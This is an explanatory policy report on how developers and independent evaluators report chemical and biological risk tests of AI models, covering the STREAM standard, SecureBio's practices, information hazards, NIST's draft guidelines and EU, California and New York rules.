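A developer that matched the best of the three reports on each criterion would have met 16 of the 23 criteria at least partly, and eight of those fully. Developers could therefore improve a good deal by doing what a competitor already does. Often they would only have to copy a few facts from the benchmark's original paper, such as the number of questions.

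None of the reports even partly met the other seven criteria. The companies gave no example questions, no full account of how they had elicited the model's best performance, and no concrete statement of what evidence would have changed their conclusion. For instance, Anthropic described a private set of 33 questions as a test of knowledge about biological weapons. Without an example, readers couldn't tell whether the model had to recall facts or to plan and reason.

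The missing statement about contrary evidence matters most. Anthropic published a threshold for each test, and OpenAI had indicative thresholds, but readers also need to know how the results combine, such as whether passing four of six thresholds puts a model in a higher risk category. Reed and colleagues accept that companies may have good reasons to prefer an overall judgment to a rigid rule. They suggest that a company register in advance an indicative set of results that would signal substantially higher risk, while remaining free to revise its view later.

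Adding human scores can change how readers interpret a report. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which showed that it had improved but not whether it was good. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores, Gemini was ahead on three of the six tests and plausibly level on the other three. At least one of those comparisons is uneven because, as Reed and colleagues point out, the experts took the virology test in a harder format than Gemini did.

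The study's sample is small and favourable. Reed and colleagues chose reports that were already among the most detailed, and some companies had published too little to compare. They also applied a standard they had helped write, and they concede that reasonable people could score some items differently. They have the impression that reports have become more detailed over time, and they ask for the exercise to be repeated on newer models.

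Some reports from 2026 supply details of the kind STREAM requires. In its *Beam Model Technical Report*, Reflection names the software it used for its chemistry benchmark and the scoring method, a "likelihood" protocol. In such a protocol, the software typically checks which answer label the model gives the highest probability, without asking it to write anything, and counts the question as correct if that label matches the key. A reader who knows this can see that the score leaves out refusals and may understate the ability of a model that does better when it reasons first. Reflection also cautions that higher accuracy on the benchmark doesn't by itself show an ability to make chemical weapons.

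The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), on a Meta model, separates public tests from private ones and acknowledges that together they don't cover every ability that could help an attacker. It reports that scores varied with the tools available and with the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a user's question), and it warns that good tools can mask differences between models. Anthropic's 2026 system cards contain far more than either report, but they still don't specify which combination of findings would have put a model over the CB-2 threshold.

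### Who gets to check?

Even a developer that completes the whole template is reporting on itself. Outside evaluators can check its account, but only on terms the developer accepts. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) reports, from earlier research, that developers decide who gets access to a model and in what form, and that evaluators who can only send prompts and read the answers can't carry out many kinds of rigorous audit. It also reports that researchers who probe a model without permission may lose their access or face legal threats. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) says outside assessments can confirm a company's safety claims and add independent methods and expertise, but it recommends them "where appropriate", which seems to let companies decide when that is.

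The AI Evaluator Forum, whose founding members include METR, RAND and SecureBio, wrote AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations. According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), the European AI Office has endorsed the standard's key provisions. SecureBio, which helped develop AEF-1, has published an account of how it applies the standard and what it does beyond it.

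SecureBio tests versions of a model that are as close as possible to the one the developer will release, with the same tools and safeguards. It also asks for a version without filters or safety training, which would show what someone could do after getting around the safeguards. Developers don't have to provide one, and the versions of GPT-5.5 that SecureBio received still had their trained refusals. In such cases, SecureBio promises to say in its public report that its access was insufficient.

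SecureBio sometimes asks a company to cover the cost of an assessment and sometimes takes no money, and it discloses which. It never accepts payment that depends on the result, and it chooses its own methods. These rules deal with the most obvious conflict of interest, but an evaluator that wants to test the next model still has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer, even if no money changes hands.

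*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) considers this problem for evaluators who work inside a company, with access to its systems, staff and documents. Rotating the evaluators would reduce the risk of their growing too close to the company. A contract that fixes access rights in advance would make it harder for the company to restrict a review after a worrying finding, although nobody can foresee every kind of access a review will need. The contract should also limit the company's control over the evaluators' notes and records, since too much control could make the assessment less independent or credible.

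Developers see SecureBio's report before publication and can identify confidential business information for removal, but they have no authority to remove a result because it is unfavourable. If SecureBio redacts anything, it states whether the redaction materially affects its conclusions. SecureBio publishes its own report or a shorter statement alongside the developer's, so that the developer can't quote its findings out of context, and it publishes corrections if it finds errors.

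This is a much stronger right to publish than an evaluator would have if the developer had to approve the text. But SecureBio publishes only where it considers disclosure appropriate, so if no report appears, outsiders can't tell whether it found something too dangerous to describe, found nothing of interest, or never tested the model. A short public notice of every assessment, with the dates and the type of access, would remove most of that doubt at very little risk.

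The field is also small. STREAM has two authors at SecureBio and two at METR. SecureBio designed the Virology Capabilities Test, runs it for developers, and helped write the rules for reporting such work. This overlap is understandable when few people have the expertise, and it isn't evidence of bias, but it does mean someone else should check SecureBio's tests as carefully as SecureBio checks the models.

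### The case for secrecy

Full disclosure could be dangerous because chemical and biological evaluations can create information hazards, which are risks that arise from the spread of true information. McCaslin and colleagues mention detailed information about how to acquire a weapon, about critical steps in an attack, or about little-known facts concerning particular pathogens. A table of results can be hazardous even without the questions, because an attacker could use it to find out which model is most helpful with which step. Publication is also irreversible, so an evaluator who is unsure has a good reason to wait.

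Secrecy also protects the test from contamination. SecureBio keeps some tasks entirely to itself and marks its test files with "canary strings", distinctive pieces of text included only to make a leaked file easy to find. It forbids companies to train on its tests and doesn't give them the solutions to its private ones.

However, Reed and colleagues suggest that companies may omit details of elicitation either because they could help attackers or because they are commercially valuable. A reader can't tell which from the omission alone. It helps if the evaluator decides in advance what counts as hazardous. SecureBio withholds material if BioTIER's experts think a model should refuse to provide it, or if people it consults in universities, civil society and government advise against publishing it.

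A report can also withhold only part of a test question. STREAM's sample of good practice blacks out a question's biological details but shows its structure, the approximate length of each hidden passage, and where it ranks in difficulty among the questions. This shows readers how demanding the test is without revealing anything they could misuse. Publishing a single example also carries far less risk of contamination than publishing the full set.

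### What secrecy costs in scrutiny

Evaluators can avoid much of the hazard by using a harmless proxy task and can then publish nearly everything about it, as Hong and colleagues did for the wet-lab trial. But outsiders can't check whether the proxy predicts the dangerous ability. Many of the practitioners McCaslin and colleagues interviewed were highly doubtful about one common proxy, in which participants write a plan on paper without doing any laboratory work.

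A trusted evaluator could test whether a safe task is a good proxy for a sensitive one by privately giving several models both tasks, then publishing only how closely the two rankings of the models agree. The evaluator would need a fair number of models, because with only five, two unrelated rankings would reach a correlation of 0.8 or more by chance about one time in 15.

If no proxy will do, the developer can show the sensitive material to a vetted reviewer, such as a government AI institute. Under STREAM, a developer loses no points for leaving out hazardous details if it confirms in its report that it gave those specific details to an independent party, and that party makes a public statement about them. Everyone else has to trust the reviewer, so the value of the arrangement depends on what the reviewer discloses in that statement. Readers would learn almost nothing from "We reviewed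 the evaluation." They would learn much more, still without any help to an attacker, if the reviewer reported that three virologists had read all 60 tasks, judged 50 of them relevant to the stated threat, and got the same score when they ran the test again.

SecureBio gives companies overall statistics instead of results for each task, so that they can't tune a model to particular tasks. If its public report contains only those statistics, readers can't see whether a model's successes are concentrated in the few abilities that matter most. Scores for groups of tasks would be a reasonable compromise, but they are less precise than an overall score. If an evaluator divides 200 tasks into ten groups of 20, a score of 50% on one group has a margin of error of about 22 points.

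Classified testing permits the least outside scrutiny. It lets government specialists compare a model's answers with secret knowledge of real weapons programmes, which no public benchmark could include. But independent chemists and biologists can't examine the method, and a government may not be able to tell a developer why its model failed. McCaslin and colleagues note that people with security clearances may know far more about the subject than many attackers do, so an uplift study that recruits only such people could miss how much a model helps a novice. A government could still publish the model version, the date, the general type of test and its conclusion. Outsiders would then know what the conclusion covers, but they would have to trust that it is accurate.

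### A complete report on a poor test

McCaslin and colleagues state that a report can meet their standard even if the evaluation it describes is badly flawed. In the washing-powder example, a developer might test its chatbot with a quiz about choosing enzymes, although the amateur's difficulty is purifying them. The developer's report could earn every point by perfectly describing the threat model, answer key, settings, margin of error and human scores, even though the quiz tests the wrong skill.

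Disclosure lets a knowledgeable reader notice this, but it doesn't ensure that such a reader exists, has time to study the report before the model's release, or can do anything about it afterwards. Even a good test has limits that no report can remove. NTI (2026), whose working group plans its own reporting template, points out that none of the usual types of evaluation directly measures biological risk.

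A reporting standard is also poor at catching omissions. Some of STREAM's requirements apply only where relevant, such as mentioning problems with the human comparison group, and McCaslin and colleagues admit that outsiders will often be unable to tell when a developer has ignored one. Developers can also leave out whole tests. They are supposed to describe any other important evidence behind their conclusions, but readers can't mark them down for omitting a test they don't know about. A company could therefore raise its average reporting score across benchmarks by dropping a poorly documented one on laboratory troubleshooting and keeping a well-documented quiz, although its readers would then know less about the risk.

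## What have NIST and other public bodies recommended or required?

Developers can leave a test out of a report partly because few rules require them to run it. NIST could recommend which tests to run, but two years after its request for comments, it doesn't appear to have issued any standard specific to chemical and biological evaluations. On 24 November 2026, the web page of NIST's AI centre still listed biosecurity and chemical weapons among the centre's subjects but included no standard for testing in either area.

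In its request, NIST wrote only that responses "may inform" its overall approach to biosecurity evaluations and mitigations. It has since published two relevant draft guidelines, AI 800-1 on misuse and AI 800-2 on automated benchmarks, along with the statistical report AI 800-3. McCaslin and colleagues, who work outside government, developed STREAM, the detailed reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks.

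### AI 800-1 and its chem-bio appendix

The closest NIST has come to a chem-bio standard is a 16-page appendix to AI 800-1, the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025). NIST released the first draft in July 2024 and revised it after comments from more than 70 experts. The second draft, released in January 2025, gave more detail on how to evaluate models and was open for comment until 15 March 2025. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Guidelines* (2024) page, last updated in January 2025, lists the document as a second public draft, and no final version seems to have followed.

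Politics may be part of the reason. The draft is based partly on Executive Order 14110, President Biden's order on AI, and uses its definition of a "dual-use foundation model". President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, within days of the draft's release.

The guidelines are voluntary and have seven objectives, from identifying risks to disclosing how the developer manages them. They recommend that, before training a model, a developer write threat profiles that identify who might misuse it, the chain of tasks that person would have to complete, which of those tasks the model could help with, and the harm that could follow. They also recommend that the developer then estimate how likely and how serious the harm is, counting only the risk the model adds beyond that of tools people already have.

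Testing starts with cheap automated tests. If these are inconclusive or suggest a risk, the developer should move on to slower, more precise ones. Evaluators should try to get the model's best performance and, when interpreting the result, allow for any additional effort an attacker could make.

For chemistry and biology, the U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests three kinds of non-state attacker: an organised violent group with some money and perhaps access to facilities, an individual with advanced scientific training, and a lone actor or small group with little expertise. It considers detailed profiles of attackers necessary mainly for models that may let them do more than they already can. Developers of other models can usually compare their model with one whose risks are better understood, so a small company does not have to hire a team of biosecurity specialists.

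### What different tests can support

The most useful part of the draft for evaluators classifies tests by how they relate to the misuse that worries people. The table applies this classification to an invented case where the task of concern is making a particular enzyme.

| Relation to the task of concern | Example | What the result can support |
|---|---|---|
| Close match | Make that enzyme | Direct evidence about the task |
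| Safe proxy | Make a harmless enzyme with similar properties | Nearly direct evidence, if both need the same skills |
| Subtask | Purify the enzyme | A poor result is strong evidence against success at the whole task |
| Similar abilities | Troubleshoot other protein experiments | Depends on how similar the abilities are |
| Simpler task | Answer questions about enzymes | Failure is reassuring, but success shows little |

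Subtasks are good for ruling out an ability because every step has to work. If a model working alone purifies the enzyme in 5% of attempts, it can't complete the whole process in more than 5%. But a model that purifies it in 95% of attempts might still fail at all the other steps. The 5% limit doesn't apply to a person who can already purify enzymes and only needs the model's help elsewhere, so the evaluator has to know who would be limited by the subtask.

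By January 2025 the U.S. AI Safety Institute thought the simpler tasks were often of limited use, because the best models matched human experts on them. It made an exception for some design work, where models were weaker.

The draft has a similar rule for red teams that test safeguards. Any proxy task they use should be at least as easy as the harmful one, so that a team that fails at the proxy would probably have failed at the harmful task too. Failure at a harder proxy would not show whether the team could have done the harmful task.

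One piece of advice in the appendix is wrong as written. The U.S. AI Safety Institute proposes that a developer compare its own model, B, with a well-studied model, A. In its example, laboratory studies have found that A provides "sufficient uplift", and the developer might conclude that B's risk is manageable because B does significantly worse than A on troubleshooting questions. But B could still be dangerous. If A raised amateurs' success rate from 10% to 60%, B might raise it to 40%. The comparison is reassuring only if the studies found that A added little, so "sufficient" may be a slip for "insufficient".

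### The draft's demands on uplift studies

The appendix also recommends that evaluators running uplift studies match participants' skills to the threat profile, measure those skills with a preliminary test rather than self-ratings, and stop the two groups from sharing information. Laboratory studies should last long enough for several attempts, because participants often improve a good deal after their first failures. Analysts may need to look closely at the best performers, who could pose a serious risk even if the average gain is small. The Beam study, for example, could have included such people despite its median of zero.

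Sample size is the hardest condition to meet. The U.S. AI Safety Institute writes that studies generally need enough participants to rule out an effect large enough to cause concern. The 2025 wet-lab trial had about 76 people per group, too few to reliably detect a doubling of the odds of success. At that trial's success rates, a study would need roughly 300 to 400 people per group, depending on the statistical test, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling.

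The trial cost $1.9 million. If costs rose in proportion to the number of participants, the larger study would cost about $7.5 million to $10 million. NIST's AI centre receives $10 million a year for all its work, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White* (2026). Running one such study a year would therefore force the centre to give up most of its other work.

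A cheaper option in the draft is to use occasional laboratory studies to improve the frequent automated tests. An organisation could run a laboratory study each year, find out which abilities mattered most to participants, and write benchmark questions about those abilities. The benchmark would still become outdated, but it would be based on evidence about where people need help.

When tests of the same model give conflicting results, the U.S. AI Safety Institute advises developers to err on the side of caution and to try hardest to avoid false negatives, meaning conclusions that a model lacks a dangerous ability it actually has. This rule is sensible for deciding whether to test further, but if developers used it to decide whether to release a model, each extra test would make a false alarm more likely, as happens when a developer has to report its highest score from several set-ups.

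### From results to safeguards

The appendix groups abilities into seven categories and sorts the categories by how much legitimate use they have. One, the integration of scientific knowledge, has many legitimate uses and some potential for misuse. Four, including laboratory assistance and laboratory automation, have important legitimate uses but could also do serious harm. The other two, which concern the spread of harmful agents and the evasion of security checks, have almost no legitimate use.

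A developer can give users different levels of access accordingly. Basic identity checks might be enough for a user who wants help with the scientific literature, while one who wants detailed laboratory assistance might also have to show an institutional affiliation. The developer might limit abilities in the last two categories to very few people and monitor their use continuously.

This classification gives evaluators another reason to report a separate score for each category, because a model that is strong on scientific knowledge needs different safeguards from one that is strong at evading security checks.

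### Which models the draft leaves out

The request for comments concerned "chem-bio AI models" such as protein design tools. AI 800-1 covers foundation models, defined there as models that have at least tens of billions of parameters and work in many fields. The U.S. AI Safety Institute acknowledges that people could misuse many smaller, specialised models, but leaves them out of the guidelines. It says in the appendix that assessing them typically requires other kinds of measurement.

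The list of abilities to test narrows this gap because it includes directing a person's use of a specialised biological or chemical tool and running such a tool directly. A language model that operates an enzyme design tool would therefore be covered, but the design tool alone would not, nor would two design tools used together, which is the combination that worried the EBRC.

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) asked NIST, in its comments on the draft, to add more detail to the chem-bio appendix. That would help people evaluating chatbots, but a developer of a small protein model would still need a separate document.

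### AI 800-2 and the limits of benchmarks

NIST released the first public draft of AI 800-2 on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. The draft covers automated benchmarks for language models and AI agents in any field. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* calls the practices preliminary and says the AI centre expects to produce voluntary guidelines for other types of evaluation later. NIST does not appear to have published a final version, and an international guide published in July still cited the first draft.

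*NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark* (Smith, 2026) summarises NIST's draft advice for evaluators. They should first write down what ability they want to measure and how they will use the result. They should then document what each benchmark measures, and whether it measures the ability directly or only a proxy for it. They should report scores with a confidence interval or standard error and avoid claims that go beyond what they tested.

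According to Smith, benchmarks work best for tasks that are structured, verifiable and stable over time, such as answering questions about enzymes that have agreed answers. They are less suitable for evaluations that are subjective, concern changing conditions or involve people. Expert ratings of how useful a model's advice would be are subjective, and uplift studies involve people. AI 800-2 therefore covers the evidence on chemical and biological risk that is cheapest to collect, while developers such as Anthropic rely partly on expert judgement for their hardest decisions.

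The draft also treats internet access during a test as an especially important choice, because a model may find the benchmark's answers online. Cutting off access prevents this but can make the test less realistic, since real users would normally have it. ABC-Bench partly avoided the problem by giving models a local copy of the manual they needed. An evaluator who did the same would have to decide in advance which documents a real user would look up.

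NIST wants evaluators to balance comparability between models, similarity to real use, and cost. These aims often conflict. A short quiz with one fixed prompt is cheap and makes models easy to compare, but a week of laboratory planning with tools is closer to what a user would do. NIST's AI 800-2 leaves the balance to the evaluator, which fits CSET's demand for flexibility. However, two careful evaluators could follow it and get results that can't be compared.

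### What the international network adds

In November 2024, NIST's centre helped found an international network of government bodies that work on AI evaluation. The network has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union. NIST says in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that the members' preliminary agreement reflects much of its own work, including AI 800-2. It also says the centre takes part to advance American interests, so members that agree on methods may still have different aims.

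The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) followed in July. It is for outside evaluators who run existing automated tests. On the dispute about flexibility, it recommends always scoring every model with the same criteria and graders, but keeping prompts and settings the same only if the evaluator wants to know how models respond to identical conditions. An evaluator who wants to know what each model is capable of may have to prompt them differently.

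Suppose model A scores 40% and model B scores 60% with the same standard prompt, but 65% and 62% with the best prompt for each. The first comparison suits a buyer whose staff will all use the standard prompt. An evaluator worried about a determined attacker needs the second, which shows that A is at least as worrying as B. But spending a month improving A's prompt and an hour on B's would bias that comparison. The guide partly addresses this by asking evaluators to document every change to a prompt, the reason for it and its effect on the results.

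The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also warns that deciding to automate marking can push evaluators towards testing abilities that software can score easily. It wants them to check automated marks against human judgements on a representative sample. In chemistry and biology, this check would help find cases like the SecureBio task whose marking may reject workable designs.

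The guide excludes uplift studies, red teaming, expert assessments and tests of AI agents. Its advice on whether a test measures the right ability would be useful to any evaluator, but it contains no rules specific to chemistry or biology.

### How the guidance meets CSET's three demands

CSET asked for standards that include caveats, leave room for tailoring and state clearly which models they target. The three documents meet the first two requests better than the third.

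| Guidance | Caveats | Flexibility | Target models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 800-1, draft | Strong: explains why results may not carry over to real attacks | Very high: developers may use alternative practices | Foundation models, but not specialised chem-bio models |
| AI 800-2, draft | Strong on uncertainty and on claims that go too far | High: evaluators choose the benchmark and procedure | Language models and AI agents in any field |
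| International network's guide | Partial: covers the limits of automated tests but not the interpretation of results | Mixed: fixed scoring, adjustable prompts | Large language models |

AI 800-1 has some of the best caveats. In it, the U.S. AI Safety Institute warns that a cheap test may suggest a danger that a more realistic test doesn't confirm, that evaluators may be unable to replicate an attacker's resources, and that harm usually depends on a chain of tasks, only some of which a model helps with. If developers repeated these warnings next to their results, they would prevent several of the mistakes people made about the wet-lab trial.

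The draft allows more flexibility than CSET's argument supports. Developers may meet its objectives in whatever way they consider appropriate. If they use an alternative practice, the draft suggests that they document why it works at least as well, but nobody has to approve the explanation. The draft also recommends that developers record every task they used, the results, and any conflicts between tests. Following this advice would make it hard for a developer to publish only its most reassuring result, but NIST would not penalize a developer for ignoring it.

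None of the three documents is specific about design tools, which CSET considered most in need of new methods. This omission matters more than any weakness in the chatbot advice, because large developers already have experienced teams for testing chatbots, while many makers of design tools have no experienced testing team.

NIST has started two other projects that take opposite approaches. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), an August draft, sets out a four-stage method for building assessments customised to an organisation's needs. The other project, described in PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance on Blind Test*, tests models on data they haven't seen, which should make memorisation much less of a problem. It starts with models that handle images and text together. A chem-bio standard could combine a customised assessment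 with some common blind tasks, but neither project is specifically about chemistry or biology.

### What NIST's centre does in practice

The centre has tested many more models than its publications cover. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind*. That month it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow it to evaluate models before and after release, including in classified settings.

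Developers often give the centre versions of their models with fewer safeguards or none. Experts from elsewhere in government can take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group on AI and national security that the centre convenes. These experts could supply knowledge that AI 800-1 calls for, since they know more than developers do about who might attempt an attack and how.

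NIST doesn't say how many of the 40 evaluations covered chemistry or biology, which tests the evaluators used, or what they found. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) gives the same total without a breakdown. Forty evaluations could mean 40 thorough studies of different models, or a few thorough studies and many short checks. The total therefore shows that developers cooperate, but it shows very little about how well anyone has tested for chemical or biological risks.

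The government has since made less of this work public. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (July 2026) reports that the Commerce Department removed the details of the three agreements from its website in May without explanation, and that in June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its model assessments. Congress began asking about the missing reports in August, according to the Associated Press.

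It isn't entirely clear when the halt began. The centre's web page still has a notice about its assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June. Either the halt began after that assessment or the administration made an exception for it. Assessments of foreign models are easier to publish in one respect, because the developers haven't given the government confidential access. But if the centre published only those assessments, readers would learn more about weaknesses in Chinese models than in the American models most of them use.

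There are good reasons to keep some chemical and biological results secret, but not to withhold everything. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft lists material that developers may be able to share safely, such as the general framework behind a threat scenario and how they chose their experts. It recommends more care with detailed scenarios and information about specific pathogens. NIST's centre could follow the same advice when publishing its own work.

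### The British institute

Like NIST's centre, the UK's AI Security Institute can't compel developers to do anything, but it seems to have more influence. Transformer reports that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the institute found and none that NIST's centre found. The UK institute also works with regulators and other government bodies, and its chief technology officer advises the prime minister on AI.

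Money explains part of the difference. Transformer reports that the British institute has more than three times the staff of NIST's centre and almost six times the funding, a smaller gap than the Associated Press reported. Published vulnerabilities are an imperfect measure of influence, because the American centre may have reported its findings privately or in classified form. But a developer that credits only one institute by name gives outsiders some evidence of which one affected its product.

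In joint pilot studies, the two bodies found that models did better on DNA and protein sequence tasks when they could run code and use standard biology software. AI 800-1 cites this as a reason to test models with the tools that human experts use. This shows how a government body can turn its own tests into general advice without publishing the questions.

### What the law requires

Some governments have gone beyond guidance and adopted rules, though these still leave evaluators much freedom. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets a quality standard for testing without naming a specific test. Companies sign the code voluntarily, and they can use it to show that they meet binding duties under the EU's AI Act. Those duties began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

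The code's chapter on safety and security applies to general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". By default, these include any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers have to assess several risks, including chemical and biological weapons. An appendix to the code requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, as the international network's guide notes. A test has internal validity if its result reflects the model and not a fault in the test, and external validity if the result also holds outside the test.

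These conditions rule out some bad evidence. A developer that reported a low score from a benchmark with a faulty answer key would fail the first, and one that treated a quiz as proof of what novices can do in a laboratory would have trouble meeting the second. Benchmarks are easy to reproduce but may be less realistic than laboratory trials, which are hard to repeat. The code's three conditions don't determine how much realism a developer may give up for reproducibility, or the reverse.

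California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly requires AI developers to explain and report what they do, without specifying any test or passing score. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places the heaviest duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These large developers must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, which include expert-level help with a chemical or biological weapon. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

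SB 53 does give voluntary standards some indirect force by requiring large developers to describe in their frameworks how they take account of national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices. If NIST published a final chem-bio standard, large developers would have to explain how they took account of it. They have much less to explain while AI 800-1 and AI 800-2 remain drafts.

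New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. State lawmakers revised it to follow California's law closely, so it also requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework but does not specify which chemical or biological test to use.

| Rule | What it requires of testing | Models covered | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Valid and reproducible evaluations, with the choice of test left open | General-purpose models with systemic risk | AI Act duties since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
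| California's SB 53 | A published framework and summaries of risk assessments | Models above 10^26 operations, with most duties on large developers | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | A published safety framework | Large developers' frontier models | January 2027 |

These thresholds also exclude most biological design tools. ESM3's developers reported using about 10^24 operations to train its largest version, a tenth of the EU's default threshold and a hundredth of California's. Like AI 800-1, these laws therefore concentrate on general-purpose models. That focus is reasonable for rules that cover many kinds of risk, but a small tool with one dangerous ability could fall outside all of them.

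### The case for voluntary guidance and the case for rules

One argument for voluntary guidance is that the tests change quickly, and an agency can revise guidance much faster than a legislature can amend a statute. If a legislature had made WMDP's biology questions the legal test in 2024, developers would now have to report scores on a benchmark that no longer distinguishes well between models. The U.S. AI Safety Institute acknowledged in AI 800-1 that the best ways to evaluate capabilities and measure misuse risk were still "in flux".

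Voluntary agreements also give evaluators access that they might lose if testing could lead directly to a penalty. Developers now often hand over versions of their models with the safeguards removed. If a bad result could block a release, some might hand over only what the law required and dispute every method. This is a drawback of tying penalties to tests, but its size is uncertain, since companies in other regulated industries give inspectors a good deal of information when the law requires it.

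The argument for rules starts with the fact that advice can be ignored. Transformer points out that neither the companies nor the rest of the government have to listen to NIST's centre. It reports that the centre apparently tested one of Anthropic's models days before the government put export controls on the model, but that the evaluation seems to have had little influence on the decision. Developers could also withdraw from voluntary agreements when they most want to avoid scrutiny, such as just before releasing a model that had done badly in their own tests.

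The Associated Press compares AI testing with car safety, where a federal agency crashes cars with dummies inside, publishes the data and sets national standards. The comparison supports a larger public role in testing, but it is a weaker argument for a fixed pass mark. Engineers can check crash tests against injuries from the many real accidents each year, but nobody has a comparable record of chemical or biological attacks made with AI. A legislature could more safely require developers to give evaluators access and report what they tested, since those duties don't depend on one benchmark being right.

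A law requiring every large developer to submit its models to NIST's centre also wouldn't stop the White House from trying to keep the results from the public. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, according to the Associated Press. But if the centre can't publish, more funding would do little to help a chemist who wants to check its methods.

The bill that a House committee advanced in June 2026 would give the centre a statutory basis, making it harder for a later administration to abolish. The centre's independence would depend on the bill's details. For chemical and biological testing, the most important details would be whether the centre gets enough money for laboratory studies, whether its remit includes specialised design tools, and whether it may publish a safe summary of its results without White House approval.
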